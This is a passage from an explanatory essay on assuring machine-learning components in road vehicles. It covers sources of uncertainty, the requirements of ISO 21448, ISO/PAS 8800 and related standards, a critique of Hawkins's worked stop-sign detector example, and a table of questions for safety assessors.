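At each level, doubt may be mild, severe or so great that no judgement is possible. A confidence interval addresses only the first two levels. A team can have very mild doubt about its measured miss rate but severe doubt about whether that rate applies on the road.

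Burton and Herd look for this doubt in three places: the assumptions about the setting, the evidence, and the steps from evidence to claim. Their example is a network that recognises pedestrians. Nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like, so doubt about the definition may reach the fourth level. The properties engineers measure, such as robustness to noise, may not be the ones that cause accidents. A detector of unfamiliar inputs raises doubt in all three places, because engineers struggle to define "unfamiliar", have few real examples to test on, and may not know whether unfamiliar inputs cause many failures.

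Some responses make the model's task easier. A car that avoids every obstacle does not need to distinguish people from other objects, and a car that slows down at every junction depends less on recognising stop signs. Developers can also restrict where the car drives, or add a second sensor so that the system can tolerate more failures by the network. Burton and Herd consider an earlier assurance case by Burton and others convincing. It covered a simple function performed by a simple kind of model, which suggests that limiting complexity helps.

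Engineers can also respond by learning more. They can analyse why the network failed in tests and turn the causes into new requirements. They can use synthetic images to test how it handles unfamiliar inputs, or record what happens on the road and widen the permitted conditions only as the evidence grows. If a record contradicts an assumption, they have to restrict the car's use or withdraw it until they have repaired the argument.

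This scheme shows an assessor where to look, but it gives no rule for how much doubt is too much, and two assessors could grade the same claim differently. Other researchers assign a numerical confidence to every claim and combine the numbers. Burton and Herd object that such numbers are themselves subjective. They conclude that statistical evidence needs qualitative argument alongside it. This seems right, because no test can establish that its own images are representative.

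### What standards and laws require

Guidance on learned components now covers all three sources of uncertainty, though mostly under other names. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction. It fits learned models well because a recogniser that misses a sign in fog usually has no defect in the ordinary sense. Fog is then a *triggering condition*, and developers have to find as many such conditions as they can. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adds requirements for AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds.

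For model fit, ISO 21448 requires acceptance criteria, which may be numerical, such as a permitted accident rate. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a pass or fail criterion for every test case. ISO's final draft also has separate sections on the role of numerical targets and on evaluating the assurance argument. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants for quantitative bounds on how well a model generalises to new data. These texts leave developers to justify a figure like 0.002.

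For input quality, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report any part of the input space in which the model does not meet its requirements, so that the rest of the car can compensate. For scope compliance, it requires a definition of the input space and measures that keep the system safe during operation. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case and includes indicators that show whether the safety case's claims still hold in service.

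AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on learned components, guides developers through the assurance case in stages. Developers check whether their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and must justify and document any shortfall. Kläs and colleagues object that documenting a shortfall does not show how much it changes the estimated failure rate. Their label term quantifies that change for one kind of defect.

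The German specification DIN SPEC 92005 comes closest to the three-source framework. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, the specification includes the 2018 classification, requirements for estimating uncertainty and examples with uncertainty wrappers. But the institute helped write the specification and Kläs was deputy chairman, so including the classification is not independent support for the framework.

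The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. Cars and aircraft have their own approval rules, and the Act's requirements reach them only through future changes to those rules.

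Work on assurance cases for general-purpose models has developed separately. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) observes that this work has focused almost entirely on dangerous capabilities, and calls for more attention to the harm these models could do in products built for a specific task. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates, including one for comparing a system's added risk when no correct answers are available to test it against. This comparison cannot replace the stop-sign calculation, which needs correct answers, but it may help where developers cannot get them.

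### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) starts from a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and derives three requirements for a detector of stop signs on British roads. The detector must find stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, rarely report a sign that is not there, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

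The first requirement sets a detection rate for frames instead of approaches. If 20 signs each appear in the same number of frames, a detector that always finds 19 of them and never finds the twentieth meets the 95% requirement, even though the vehicle would drive past one of the signs without detecting it.

Hawkins then replaces the three requirements with a single score, a *mean average precision* of at least 0.90. The score is higher when a detector finds more signs with fewer false reports. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs, never finds the rest and makes no false reports has an average precision of 0.90. It passes, although it misses twice as many signs as the 95% requirement allows. Hawkins says that developers have to justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the original requirements, but the example contains no such calculation and no confidence level.

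The data were collected on German roads with a different camera. The team removes signs that do not exist in Britain and accepts the change of camera because the two cameras have comparable performance and identical resolution. But the data still include no British roads, where traffic and most signs are on the other side, and the new camera is still outside the tested scope despite its matching resolution.

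In the robustness test, the detector kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. A car cannot use this limit until someone establishes what visibility in metres it corresponds to.

Hawkins wrote the example to illustrate the process, so these gaps are not evidence of flaws in a real product. They do show that an argument can contain every document the standard requires and still lack an important step.

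### Questions for an assessor

An assessor cannot repeat all the tests, but can ask for the evidence on which the claim depends most.

| Subject | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What accident rate does the recogniser's target come from, and which backup systems does it assume? | A fault tree, with data on how often the recogniser and its backups fail together |
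| Model fit | How many different signs were in the final test, and had the team used any of them before? | A count of signs and routes, dated records of data use, and an upper bound at a stated confidence level |
| Input quality | Which conditions raise the miss rate, and can the car measure them? | Misses counted for each condition on real images, with readings from the car's own sensors |
| Input quality | What does the car do after a warning, and how often does it get a false one? | Trials of the whole car, including the time and distance it needs to respond |
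| Scope compliance | Who estimated the share of use outside the scope, and how large could it be before the claim fails? | Fleet records, the experts' reasoning and a calculation of the margin |
| Scope compliance | How will the manufacturer notice that signs or roads have changed? | Regular checks of labelled images from the road, and a date for the next full test |
| Test data | How many stop signs did the annotators overlook? | A comparison with an independent list of signs |
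| Whole argument | Which assumption, if false, would raise the failure rate most? | A recalculation without that assumption, and a record of attempts to disprove it |
| Whole argument | What would make the manufacturer restrict or withdraw the car? | Limits set before release, with a named person who has the authority to act on them |

The assessor should also ask who chose the figures. If the team that wants to sell the car also estimated *s*, decided which labels to recheck and picked the confidence level, someone outside the team should repeat at least the estimates that take up most of the target.
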